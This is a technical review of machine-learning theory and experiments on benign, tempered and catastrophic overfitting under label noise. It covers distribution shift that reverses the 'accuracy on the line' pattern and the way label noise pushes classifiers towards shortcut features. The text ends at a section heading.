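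η + exp(−c‖m‖⁴/d),

where c is a constant. If labels flip at random, even a perfect classifier disagrees with a fraction η of the test labels, so the second term bounds the cost of having fitted the noise.

Chatterji and Long show that, with enough features, the losses on any two training examples stay within a constant factor of each other. This keeps the large loss on a mislabelled example from dominating training. The small model's coefficients are similarly balanced. At a = 0.4, a flipped example's coefficient is only 2.3 times that of a clean one.

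They compare the irrelevant features to slack variables, which in optimisation let a solution meet a difficult constraint in exchange for a penalty. Here the constraint is to fit a wrong label.

The theorem is conservative. It assumes that d exceeds a constant times n² log n, which for a thousand examples is about seven million features times the constant, whereas the small model already has negligible error at 100,000 features. The exponent in the bound also does not include n, while the corresponding expression in the small model, nμ⁴/(kσ⁴), improves with more examples.

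A simulation in the same paper shows both ends of the window. Chatterji and Long used 100 training examples, 5% of them with flipped labels, and 100 weakly relevant features that each agreed with the true class 70% of the time. They added up to 2,900 features set by coin flips. As the number of these random features grew, the test error first fell and then rose, while the training error was zero in every run.

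They also point to an earlier theorem by Jiashun Jin, which shows that even without label noise, no method can learn to classify if useful features are too rare and weak among the irrelevant ones. The upper end of the window is therefore partly due to a limit on learning in general, not just to interpolation.

### Dense and sparse interpolators

All of this relies on spreading the noise over many weights. A training method that prefers a few large weights fits the same labels and pays more for them, as Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Foolish Crowds Support Benign Overfitting*, proved for linear regression. In their setting, a few features have variance 1 and carry the whole signal, and many others have a small equal variance. They show that an interpolator with at most s non-zero weights among d features has an excess risk of at least a constant times

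(noise variance) · n / (s · log²(3d/s)).

The squared noise in the labels totals about n times the noise variance, and the interpolator has to fit all of it. Fitting it with the strong features distorts the signal. If the interpolator uses s of the weak features instead, each weight has to be large, and the errors on a new example no longer average out.

The best-known sparse interpolator is basis pursuit, which minimises the sum of the absolute weights (the ℓ₁ norm) instead of the length of the weight vector. It sets all but at most n weights to zero, so its excess risk cannot fall faster than 1/log²(3d/n). With five signal features, n² features in all and a variance of 1/n² for each weak feature, the excess risk of the dense minimum-norm interpolator falls at least as fast as 1/n, while that of basis pursuit falls no faster than 1/log² n. Going from a thousand examples to a million reduces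 1/n a thousandfold but 1/log² n only fourfold.

Basis pursuit does worse in this comparison even though the true weights are sparse. It favors sparse weights, which suits the signal, but fitted noise does the least harm when it is spread over many small weights. Chatterji and Long credit Muthukumar and colleagues with an earlier proof of the same lower bound for the case where the features have equal variance and there is no signal.

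In this report's terms, basis pursuit has low nuisance density but high nuisance sensitivity. The sensitivity, not the density, raises the error on data like the training data. In the small model, the error formula includes the length of u but not the number of its non-zero entries.

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, cover the cases between and beyond these two. They consider interpolators that minimise the ℓ_p norm, (Σ|wᵢ|^p)^{1/p}, where p = 2 gives the ordinary length and p closer to 1 favours sparser solutions. For one signal feature and k nuisance features, their sufficient condition for benign overfitting in regression is roughly

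(σ/μ)² · k^(2 − 2/p) ≪ n ≪ k^min(2 − 2/p, 1).

At p = 2, this condition again requires λ to be small and k to be much larger than n. At p = 1.5 and n = 1,000, k must be far above about 32,000. At p = 1.1 with the same n, k must be far above 3 × 10¹⁶, which is larger than in any dataset.

At p = 1 the guarantee fails, and Barzilai and Shamir give a counterexample. Its features take only the values +s and −s, and there are more than 2n·2ⁿ of them for n examples. With probability at least one in five, the excess risk of basis pursuit is then at least the noise variance times (log n)/9, which grows with n. Earlier work had proved that basis pursuit overfits benignly for Gaussian features with the same variances. With so many two-valued features, however, every pattern of signs across the training examples almost certainly occurs in some feature. Basis pursuit then chooses the signal weight that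 minimises the largest residual instead of the average squared residual, so a single extreme label can determine that weight.

The condition can also fail when p is large. The idealised version of Adam mentioned earlier limits the largest single weight, which corresponds to p = ∞. The left side of the condition then becomes (σ/μ)²k² ≪ n. With μ = 10, σ = 1 and n = 1,000, k would have to be both far below 316 and far above 1,000, so the guarantee never applies. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, but its failure here shows that results for gradient descent do not automatically carry over to the optimisers people use for large networks.

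### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

The favourable theorems let the number of features grow faster than the number of examples. With real data, the number of pixels in an image stays the same when someone collects more images. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, therefore asked what happens when only the number of examples increases. Besides benign overfitting, they define two other outcomes for a classifier with K equally common classes:

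- Overfitting is tempered if the test error levels off above the lowest possible value but below the error of random guessing, 1 − 1/K.
- It is catastrophic if the error approaches that of random guessing. In regression, the squared error grows without limit instead.

In the small model, fitting wrong labels does more harm as the training set grows, because there is more noise to fit with the same number of features. With k = 100,000, μ = 10 and 10% wrong labels, the minimum-norm interpolator makes almost no test errors after training on 1,000 examples, but its test error is 9% after 50,000 examples and 33% after 90,000. Beyond about 100,000 examples, the classifier can no longer interpolate.

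Mallinar and colleagues worked out the three outcomes for kernel regression, which is linear regression on a very large set of features computed from the input. Kernel regression also describes extremely wide neural networks in one idealised regime. If the i-th largest feature variance falls as 1/i^α, the squared error on noisy test labels tends to α times the noise variance, so overfitting is tempered. For the Laplace kernel, and for idealised wide networks with the common ReLU activation, α is 1 + 1/d, where d is the dimension of the data. The excess error is then 1/d of the noise variance, which is close to benign in high dimensions. For the Gaussian kernel, the variances fall faster than any power of 1/i, and overfitting is catastrophic. The calculation uses approximations from statistical physics, and its results matched the simulations well.

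Actual networks do worse than the 1/d rule suggests. Mallinar and colleagues trained a large image network, a Wide ResNet, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, varying the share of flipped labels and the number of images. As the number of images grew, the test error converged to a level clearly above zero, which was higher when more labels were flipped. In their classification experiments, this limiting error appeared to match the share of flipped labels, so a network trained with 10% flipped labels misclassifies about 10% of correctly labelled test images. Even when every input had the same true label, a small network trained to fit all the noisy labels did not learn to give that label for every input.

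The nearest-neighbour rule also produces a slope of one when neighbouring points share the same true class. It gives each new input the label of the closest training example, and that label is wrong with probability η. The rule fits its training data perfectly, but it passes each wrong label on to every new input closest to the mislabelled example.

Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, proved the same slope for deep networks with binary weights and units that output 0 or 1. The result covers both the smallest network that fits all the training labels and a network drawn at random from all those that fit them. If labels flip independently with probability η, the error approaches 2η(1 − η) on noisy test labels, which corresponds to η on clean ones. At η = 0.1, the error is 18% on noisy labels and 10% on clean labels, and if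 the flips may depend on the input, the bound for noisy labels rises to about 28%.

The proof assumes at least 16 layers and, for the random network, layers wider than the number of examples to the power ¾. It does not cover gradient descent, so it supports the slope found in experiments but does not explain it for networks trained in the usual way.

A regression network can fall into two of the classes at once, depending on how its error is measured. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, studied networks with one input and one hidden layer that fit noisy labels with the smallest possible weights. As data increase, the average absolute error stays bounded, but the squared error grows without limit. It grows because some training inputs lie very close together but have different labels. The network has to change steeply between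 them, and it overshoots into a tall, narrow spike. If the inputs lie on an evenly spaced grid, no two are that close, and the squared error stays bounded too. In classification the height of a spike matters little, because only the sign of the output counts.

### Smooth functions in a fixed dimension

The low-dimensional failures are not specific to one network or kernel. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, proved that a preference for smooth functions is not enough to make overfitting benign when the dimension is fixed. They measure smoothness by the Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of a function and its derivatives up to a chosen order. They show that, with high probability, every interpolator whose norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible has excess loss above a positive constant, however many training examples there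 are.

The argument has three steps:

1. A function can fit any set of labels by placing a separate smooth bump on each training point. The norm of this function is an upper limit for the smallest norm.
2. A fixed share of the training points have noisy labels and are not unusually close to their neighbours.
3. A function that satisfies the norm limit cannot return to the right value immediately beside such a point, so it is wrong in a whole region around it.

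With n examples, each of these regions takes up roughly 1/n of the space. As n grows, the regions get smaller but more numerous, so their total volume does not shrink. By contrast, in the high-dimensional linear model, a new input is nearly perpendicular to every memorised example, so each one has little effect on the prediction.

The theorem may imply little about photographs. It requires the inputs to have a density bounded away from zero over a region of d-dimensional space, while photographs probably occupy a very thin part of pixel space. The derivative order also has to lie between d/p and 1.5d/p, where p is now the exponent in the Sobolev norm. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, and p = 2, the functions must have more than 1,536 derivatives. The constant also depends on d, so the guaranteed harm could be tiny.

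Theorems that establish benign overfitting rely on assumptions at least as far from practice. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a result by Kornowski and colleagues on two-layer networks that requires the input dimension to be at least of order n² log n, where n is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, images with 3,072 pixel values would meet this requirement for a training set of up to about 30 images.

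### How much room real networks have

Large networks have many more parameters than pixels, so the number of parameters might be the better measure of how thinly they can spread noise. In *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) investigated this after getting different results on two datasets. When they trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the training data, its performance on validation images did not get worse. When they trained a larger ResNet on ImageNet for 500 passes through the data instead of the usual 90, the validation loss reached its minimum midway and then rose. A rise in loss is weaker evidence of harm than a fall in accuracy, because loss can rise when a model only becomes more confident in its existing wrong answers.

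They suggest that two differences together explain the result. ImageNet has more wrong labels, and a ResNet has only about ten parameters for each of its million images, compared with about 200 for each CIFAR-10 image. To support this, they proved a theorem about linear classifiers for two Gaussian clouds, with a fixed ratio r of features to examples. With correct labels, the error of the maximum-margin classifier goes to zero as data increase. With a share η of flipped labels, it stays above the smaller of 2.3% and

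(η/(cr)) · exp(−cr/η),

where c is a constant. This lower bound is positive for every fixed r, so overfitting is not benign. It also shrinks extremely fast as r grows. For the minimum-norm interpolator in the small model, with a strong signal and 10% wrong labels, the error levels off at 9% for two features per example but at only 0.003% for ten.

Experiments with flipped labels partly support the explanation. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped between 10% and 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels. Validation accuracy rose and then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels, and it fell more steeply when more labels were flipped. They also made the network up to four times as wide while keeping 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy at the end of training rose with width, with the largest gains among the narrower networks, while the best accuracy reached during training hardly changed. Extra width therefore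 reduced the harm from fitting wrong labels but had little effect on how well the network learned the signal, as the linear theory predicts.

However, the linear theory predicts a smaller loss of accuracy than networks show. A linear classifier with 200 suitable nuisance features per example would make almost no errors at 10% label noise, but a ResNet with about 200 parameters per image loses accuracy noticeably. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how parameter counts in linear models relate to those in networks. A network's parameters evidently do not act as that many separate, equally weak features, so its effective rank for fitting noise harmlessly must be far lower than its parameter count. Nobody in this line of work has measured that rank for a trained image classifier.

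## The case that the cost appears when the test data change

A classifier that is more accurate than another on data like its training data is usually also more accurate on data from a different distribution. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) documented this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour rules to large neural networks. They plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. For most pairs of test sets, the points lay close to a straight line.

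A line fits best on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations of a Gaussian variable, so that 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, a line accounts for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 CIFAR-10 models tested on a newly collected version of that dataset. It accounts for 98.4% among 162 satellite-image models, which were trained on photographs from 2002 to 2013 and whose accuracy on changed data was measured in their worst region in photographs from 2016 to 2018. Changing the network size, training length or number of training images moved a model along the line but not away from it.

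Accuracy is usually lower on the changed data. But where the pattern called accuracy on the line holds, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to do better on the changed data, so a developer can simply choose the model with the best in-distribution accuracy. The pattern does not always hold. On tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from 50% to 95%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the line can also be an artefact of pooling different kinds of test examples.

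Miller and colleagues also prove that the line appears in a simple model. Two classes form Gaussian clouds around opposite centres in d dimensions. In the new data, the centres are closer together by a factor α and have moved a fixed distance along a random direction, while the spread of the clouds has changed by a factor r. The probit accuracy of any linear classifier is about α/r times its old value, with an error that shrinks as 1/√d. With α = 0.7 and r = 1, an accuracy of 90% drops to about 82%, and one of 95% to about 88%. The proof requires the direction of the move to be independent of the classifiers' weights. If an adversary who knows the weights picks the direction, the accuracies may no longer fall on the line.

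Sanyal and colleagues study a change of this second kind, in which nuisance features shift in the direction opposite to the classifier's weights on them. They argue that classifiers that have fitted wrong labels can then show the opposite pattern, called "accuracy on the wrong line", in which models that are more accurate in distribution are less accurate out of distribution.

### A bound on errors under an aligned shift

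In Theorem 1 of *Accuracy on the wrong line*, some linear rule that uses only the signal features classifies every example correctly. The test inputs are x + δ, where the random shift δ leaves the signal features alone. On the nuisance features, its components are independent, with means νᵢ and with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ. The learned classifier w has m non-zero weights on nuisance features, so m is its nuisance density. For inputs with a positive score, the theorem has three conditions:

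- Every non-zero nuisance weight has an absolute value between τ and M.
- The average shift runs against these weights: −Σ wᵢνᵢ ≥ γ Σ |wᵢ| for some γ > 0, where both sums run over the m nuisance features in use.
- The margin is small: no score w·x exceeds τγm.

Let C be the largest positive score. The probability that the shift pushes an input's score from positive to zero or below is then at least 1 − e^(−Γ), with

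Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²).

The proof compares the average fall in the score with the variation around that average. By the first two conditions, the average fall is at least τγm, and the standard deviation of the fall is at most σM√m. The score stays positive only if the actual fall is less than C, which is τγm − C below the smallest possible average. The Chernoff bound, a standard tail bound for sums of independent variables, limits the probability of this to e^(−Γ). The preprint's proof has minor errors in the intermediate lines, but the final bound is correct.

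If there are 200 nuisance weights of 0.1, then τ = M = 0.1. With γ = 0.25, σ = 1 and a largest score of 3, the average fall is 0.1 × 0.25 × 200 = 5, which is more than the largest score. Then Γ = 200 × (0.025 − 0.015)² / 0.02 = 1, so the shift causes a wrong answer with probability at least 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. With 100 such weights the average fall is only 2.5, so the third condition fails and the theorem gives no guarantee.

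The second classifier can still fail. For a Gaussian shift we can calculate the error exactly, and it is 31% at a score of 3.

| Nuisance weights of size 0.1 | Average fall in the score | Error guaranteed by the theorem | Exact error at a score of 3 (Gaussian shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | none | 31% |
| 120 | 3 | 0% | 50% |
| 200 | 5 | 63% | 92% |
| 400 | 10 | 99.8% | 99.98% |

The error rises with the number of weights, m, because the average fall grows in proportion to m, while its variation grows only in proportion to √m. An aligned shift gives the many small nuisance contributions the same sign, so they add up instead of mostly cancelling as they do on data like the training data. The error depends on how large the nuisance weights are relative to the scores, so multiplying the whole weight vector by ten doesn't change it, since τ, M and C all grow too.

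The first condition suits sparse classifiers. In the minimum-norm interpolator, the smallest of 100,000 nuisance weights is almost zero. That makes τ almost zero, so the third condition fails. The same proof works without τ and M, however, if we keep the sum of the absolute nuisance weights, ‖u‖₁, and their length, ‖u‖. Whenever γ‖u‖₁ exceeds C, it gives

Γ = (γ‖u‖₁ − C)² / (2σ²‖u‖²).

This version applies to the earlier numerical example with 1,000 training examples, 100,000 nuisance features and a strong signal (μ = 100). With one label in ten flipped, ‖u‖₁ is about 15, so an aligned shift of 0.05 standard deviations per feature is enough to cancel the signal's contribution of 0.79. With correct labels, ‖u‖₁ is about 0.25, and the shift would have to be about four standard deviations per feature. But both classifiers make almost no errors on new data from the original source.

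For a given length of u, the sum ‖u‖₁ is largest when the weight is spread evenly over all features. Spreading fitted noise thinly makes overfitting benign when the test data come from the training distribution, but it also leaves the classifier most exposed to a small aligned shift in every feature.

### One bad classifier and a reversed line

Theorem 1 does not involve label noise. Noise matters only because fitting wrong labels enlarges the nuisance weights, a claim Sanyal and colleagues try to establish in their Proposition 3. The theorem also concerns one classifier at a time. For the line to reverse, the shift would also have to do more harm to classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy.

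Sanyal and colleagues try to connect in-distribution accuracy with accuracy under the shift in a corollary that uses ρ, roughly the share of inputs that receive a small score on one side of zero. A larger ρ means the shift can change more predictions. They also claim that the in-distribution error is at most 1 − ρ, so a larger ρ would go with better in-distribution accuracy. This bound is wrong, because ρ includes inputs with small scores whether or not the classifier gets them right. A classifier that gives every input a small positive score has ρ = 1, but it misclassifies half of the data if the classes are equally common.

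The corollary has another error. It allows a mixture of shifts, some of which lower scores while others raise them, and its bound counts both kinds as turning positive scores negative, which only the shifts that lower scores can do. If every input has a small positive score and half of the shifts raise scores, at most about half of the predictions change, but the printed bound can come close to all of them. A corrected bound has to count shifts that lower scores only for inputs with positive scores, and shifts that raise scores only for inputs with negative scores.

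Theorem 1 therefore explains how an aligned shift can severely reduce the accuracy of a classifier that has fitted noise. The experiments are needed to determine whether such a shift also reverses the ranking of classifiers.

### The simulation

The simulation uses 300 features. The first carries the signal, and the other 299 are Gaussian nuisance features with a variance of 0.1 (a standard deviation of about 0.32). Sanyal and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels and trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss and sets many weights to exactly zero. They varied the training set size between roughly 160 and 400 examples to get classifiers of different accuracy.

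Sanyal and colleagues measured in-distribution accuracy on new examples with correct labels. For the out-of-distribution test, they shifted each nuisance feature against the sign of its weight in the trained classifier, by an average of 0.25 with a variance of 0.001. They repeated the experiment at other noise rates. The table gives the approximate ranges they plotted.

| Flipped training labels | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
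|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92–96% | 80–88% |
| 5% | 85–90% | 60–70% |
| 10% | 72–84% | 51–57% |
| 15% | 64–80% | 50–54% |
| 20% | 56–72% | 50–53% |

Without flipped labels, the two accuracies rise together. As the noise rate increases, the relationship weakens and then becomes nearly inverse. As the theorem assumes, the number and average size of the classifiers' non-zero nuisance weights also grow faster with training set size when there is more noise.

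In the table, flipping one label in ten lowers out-of-distribution accuracy by about thirty points. The reversal at 20% noise is much smaller, taking place within a range of about three points just above 50%.

That range arises because the shift lowers every score, whatever the input's true class. It turns correct answers on the positive class into wrong ones but cannot reduce accuracy on the negative class. Once all scores are negative, the classifier is right on half of the test data, so accuracy stops falling at about 50%. Most of the reversal at high noise rates seems to be the last part of this drop in accuracy. A shift that pushed each class towards the other could take accuracy far below 50%, and the reversal might then be much larger.

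The larger problem is that the shift is derived from the weights it is meant to test. Among all shifts that move no feature by more than 0.25 on average, this one lowers the scores the most, and it is large, at about 0.8 standard deviations of each nuisance feature. When Sanyal and colleagues turned the shift away from the worst direction, the accuracies remained inversely related for angles below 45 degrees and became more positively related beyond that. The simulation shows how a shift aligned with the weights affects a classifier that has fitted noise, but it can't establish that shifts in real data are aligned in this way.

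Another check in the paper adds little for the same reason. For training sets of different sizes, Sanyal and colleagues counted the test inputs whose scores were small enough to meet the theorem's condition. The share of these inputs closely matched the actual error under the shift. But the shift is nearly the same for every input, so it lowers every score by nearly the same known amount. A positive score then becomes negative almost exactly when it is smaller than that amount, so the match between the share and the error follows from the experiment's design.

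### Whether the simulated classifiers interpolate

The paper's claim is about classifiers that fit every wrong label, and a linear classifier can do this even on the largest training sets. Those have about 400 examples, and with 300 features, Cover's limit for random labels is about 600. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, prove for logistic models that the limit is higher when the labels depend on the features, as most of them do here.

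However, the penalised regression may not find such a rule, because the penalty grows with the size of the weights and the best trade-off may leave some flipped labels unfitted. Sanyal and colleagues do not report the training error for these runs. The classifiers clearly fitted a lot of noise, since their in-distribution accuracy at 20% flips is 56–72%, while the signal feature supports more than 90%. The simulation is therefore good evidence of the effects of large nuisance weights, but it does not isolate the effect of a perfect fit.

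The direction of the line also depends on how the classifiers differ. In an appendix, Sanyal and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty while keeping the noisy data fixed. A stronger penalty reduced the nuisance weights and raised both accuracies by several points. Classifiers trained on noisy labels therefore lie on an ordinary rising line when compared across penalties, and the reversal appears only in the comparison across training set sizes.

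The simulation will be hard to repeat because the printed recipe must differ in some way from the data that Sanyal and colleagues used. The recipe centres 90% of the negative class at −1 on the signal feature and the remaining 10% at +2, beyond most of the positive class, which is centred at +1. No linear rule could classify more than about 93% of data like this correctly, but the noise-free classifiers reach about 97%.

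### Coloured digits

The shift in the image experiments isn't built from the model's weights. The first experiment uses Colored MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits in which colour is a spurious feature. The task is to tell digits below five from the rest. Sanyal and colleagues flipped a share η of the labels and then coloured the digits so that colour was correlated with the label. Colour and label go together for 35% of the images in one training group and 70% in the other, but for only 10% in the test set, which has correct labels. They trained three-layer networks, with between 16 and 2,048 units per layer, until the networks fitted every training label.

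| Flipped training labels | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Relation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94–95% | 85–88% | positive |
| 15% | 84–87% | 53–55% | positive |
| 20% | 83–86% | 46–49% | negative |
| 25% | 80–83% | 41–44% | negative |

As in the simulation, accuracy drops well before the reversal. With 15% of the labels flipped, networks lose more than thirty points of accuracy out of distribution and about nine in distribution, but the networks that do better in distribution still do better out of distribution. This relation changes sign somewhere between 15% and 20%.

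Accuracy below 50% on a two-class task is worse than guessing, so it needs an explanation. The networks must be using a feature that usually indicates the wrong class in the test set, and the experiment includes one by design, the colour. The colour also appears to depend on the recorded label, even when that label is wrong. If so, a "3" labelled "five or more" often has the colour that goes with its wrong label, and a network can use the colour to help fit that label. This mechanism differs from the one in Theorem 1, where the classifier fits wrong labels using features that have no connection with any label.

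The strength of the colour correlation in training is unclear. If the two percentages are taken literally and the groups are of equal size, colour matches the label in 52.5% of the training images. Such a weak cue would do little to help a network predict the label, so the real correlation was probably stronger than the description suggests.

### Satellite images

The largest experiment uses satellite photographs from a dataset called FMoW. The original dataset has no strong link between what a photograph shows and the region it comes from. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, created a link of adjustable strength by selecting images so that certain objects come mostly from certain regions. Sanyal and colleagues used five objects, each paired with a region, such as smokestacks with Europe and places of worship with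 Africa. In 90% of the training images, the object appears in its paired region.

They added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and fine-tuned about 400 networks pretrained on ImageNet. The networks came from five standard architectures and differed in width, learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The out-of-distribution test set is the dataset's original test set, which contains later photographs and does not follow the artificial pairing.

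| Label noise | Objects paired with regions | Training labels fitted | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Relation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | yes | all | 45–75% | 40–46% | negative |
| none | yes | all | 80–92% | 51–60% | positive |
| 50% | yes | not all | 60–80% | 36–54% | positive, but weaker |
| 50% | no | not stated | 48–64% | 42–45% | close to zero |

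The first row is the best evidence for a reversal outside a simulation. Nobody designed the shift around the networks' weights. The accuracies are also well above the roughly 20% expected from guessing among five classes, so a floor effect cannot explain the pattern. The second row shows that the pairing with regions does not cause a reversal when the labels are correct.

The noise rate limits what these experiments show about ordinary datasets. With five classes, half of the labels can be wrong and the correct class will still be the most common label for each kind of object, so the networks have something to learn. But measured error rates in real datasets reach only roughly 10%. On the coloured digits, the relation was still positive at 15% noise. Neither image experiment shows the relation reversing at a realistic noise rate.

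In the small linear model, raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 40% makes the aligned shift needed to cancel the signal about six times smaller, because the nuisance weights grow while the signal's contribution shrinks. A classifier trained on heavily mislabelled data is therefore much easier to disrupt with such a shift than one trained on data with typical errors, although the model also implies that 10% is enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

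The third row is meant to show that the reversal requires a perfect fit. It contains networks that Sanyal and colleagues stopped early, regularised more strongly or made narrower. These networks differ from the others in more than their training error. Some may have learned too little, which would lower both accuracies and produce a positive relation by itself. Sanyal and colleagues suspect that training on noisy labels contributes to the effect even before the fit is perfect, and that the effect is strongest once every label is fitted. The weaker relation in this row is consistent with that.

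The last row matters most for the mechanism. Without the pairing of objects and regions, the networks still had half of their labels corrupted and plenty of irrelevant detail to memorise them with, but the relation between the accuracies vanished rather than becoming negative. This result departs from the linear relation that Miller and colleagues found in satellite images, but it is weaker than the conclusion that *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) draws from the paper, that noisy data and nuisance features can turn the correlation negative. They did so in the simulation, under a shift built for the purpose, but on satellite images the reversal also required a shortcut.

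Sanyal and colleagues treat the shortcut as a source of further nuisance features. A network tends to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label. Once it relies on the region, it hardly needs the more complex features that identify the object, so it can use them, like any irrelevant detail, to memorise wrong labels. The network then has more nuisance features than the data contain.

A more direct explanation is that label noise makes the networks rely more on the region, which misleads them once the pairing disappears. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because its test set changes both the pairing and the date of the photographs. Later photographs with the old pairing would be a better test. The reversal should remain on those photographs if memorised detail causes the harm, and largely disappear if reliance on the region does.

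## The case that wrong labels push classifiers towards shortcuts

On the satellite photographs, label noise reversed the relation between the two accuracies only when the training data also contained a shortcut. Noise may therefore do some of its harm by making a classifier rely more on the shortcut. Qiao and Low (2024) argue for this in *Understanding Domain Generalization* by counting the examples a classifier has to memorise.

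### Counting the examples to memorise

Suppose the signal determines the true class, and a shortcut agrees with it on a share γ of the n training examples. Those examples are the majority (cows on grass and camels on sand), and the rest are the minority (cows on sand and camels on grass). Each label then flips with probability η.

A classifier that uses only the signal and the nuisance features has to memorise every flipped example, which makes ηn in all. A classifier that uses the shortcut instead of the signal has to memorise every example whose recorded label disagrees with the shortcut:

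- majority examples with a flipped label, of which there are γηn
- minority examples with a correct label, of which there are (1 − γ)(1 − η)n.

Subtracting ηn from their sum leaves n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η), the number of extra examples that the shortcut-based classifier must memorise. For n = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the counts are as follows.

| Wrong labels, η | Memorised with the signal | Memorised with the shortcut | Advantage of the signal |
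|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 255 | 5 |

Both classifiers have to memorise the flipped majority examples, so they differ only in how many minority examples they have to memorise. The shortcut classifier has to memorise a camel on grass labelled "camel". If the label flips to "cow", it agrees with the grass, and the signal-based classifier has to memorise the example instead. One flipped label among ten minority examples therefore reduces the signal's advantage from 10 to 9 − 1 = 8.

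A few wrong labels can therefore have a large effect if they are concentrated in the minority. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests training methods with up to 60% label noise in minority groups and no added noise elsewhere. If six of the ten minority labels are wrong, the signal-based classifier has to memorise six examples and the shortcut-based one only four, even though 0.6% of all labels are wrong. Annotators could make such errors if the background misleads them too.

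### The norm condition

Gradient descent favours short weight vectors, so the count matters through the memorisation cost. Let C be the average amount that memorising one example adds to the squared norm. The signal-based classifier then has a squared norm of about ‖w_signal‖² + ηnC, where w_signal holds its weights on the signal features. The shortcut-based one has ‖w_shortcut‖² plus C for each of its own memorised examples. The shortcut-based classifier is the shorter of the two if

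‖w_signal‖² − ‖w_shortcut‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C.

This is Theorem 4.2 of Qiao and Low. The left side measures how much more weight the signal requires than the shortcut. This could be large if an animal's outline is harder to pick out than the colour of the ground. A higher noise rate or a more reliable shortcut lowers the right side, making the condition easier to meet. More examples raise the right side, though researchers disagree about whether more data help in practice.

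The theorem assumes that the signal features alone separate the classes perfectly before any labels flip, that there are far more Gaussian nuisance features than examples, and that the shortcut takes no more weight than the signal. It compares two extreme classifiers, but training can produce a mixture of them, which Qiao and Low note would have a smaller norm still. The theorem can therefore show that training will not settle on the signal alone, but not how much weight the shortcut gets.

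### Whether noise changes the mixture

A further difficulty is that the left side of the condition also depends on the noise. The signal-based classifier puts less weight on the signal when more labels are wrong, as the small model showed.

The weights of the minimum-norm interpolator are a linear function of the recorded labels. Random flips multiply the average label of each example by 1 − 2η, so on average they shrink the weights on the signal and on the shortcut by the same factor, and the ratio between the two does not change. In the small model, the difference in squared norm between the signal-based and shortcut-based classifiers shrinks by (1 − 2η)² but never changes sign, so noise does not make this interpolator switch from one feature to the other.

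It can still do much more harm to the minority. Add a shortcut to the small model, with the same size μ as the signal. If the signal contributes a to the score and the shortcut b, they support the true class by a + b on majority examples and by only a − b on minority examples. Minimising the norm as before gives

a + b = (1 − 2η) · γ/(γ + λ/2)

a − b = (1 − 2η) · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + λ/2),

where λ = kσ²/(nμ²) again measures how weak the signal is. The table uses n = 1,000, k = 100,000, σ = 1, μ = 30 and γ = 0.99, with the same share of flipped labels in both groups.

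| Wrong labels, η | Majority support, a + b | Minority support, a − b | Nuisance norm | Minority test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.01 | negligible |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 25% |

The majority error is negligible in every row. The shortcut contributes 72% as much as the signal throughout, so the classifier's reliance on it does not grow. Minority errors appear because the shortcut leaves minority examples with only a small margin in favour of the correct label, and the growing nuisance weights can overturn it. A rise in minority errors under label noise therefore does not by itself show that the classifier relies more on the shortcut.

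This calculation applies to classifiers that give every training example the same margin. The maximum-margin classifier does so only when there are very many nuisance features. With fewer, its weights are no longer linear in the labels, and noise can change the mixture.

### The simulation

Qiao and Low simulated a case with only three times as many nuisance features (3,000) as examples (1,000). They used five signal features and five shortcut features, with γ = 0.99. The signal and the shortcut were equally strong and equally noisy, so neither was easier to learn. The classifier was a logistic regression with a very small penalty on the squared weights.

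Without label noise, the classifier labelled minority test examples almost perfectly. As more labels were flipped, its error rose far more on the minority than on the majority. In a version with one signal feature and one shortcut feature, the plotted decision boundary tilted towards the shortcut as noise increased, so the mixture did change here. When the two extreme classifiers were also trained, the shortcut-based one had the larger norm without noise and tended to have the smaller norm with it, while the difference between their feature weights changed relatively little.

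The tilt probably arises because noise changes which examples influence the classifier. Without noise, most majority examples lie well beyond the smallest margin and hardly affect the classifier, so the few minority examples have a large influence and push it towards the signal. Noise shrinks the margins, so hundreds of majority examples each affect the fit slightly and together dilute the minority's influence. Qiao and Low similarly suggest that noise reduces the effective number of minority examples.

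### Coloured digits

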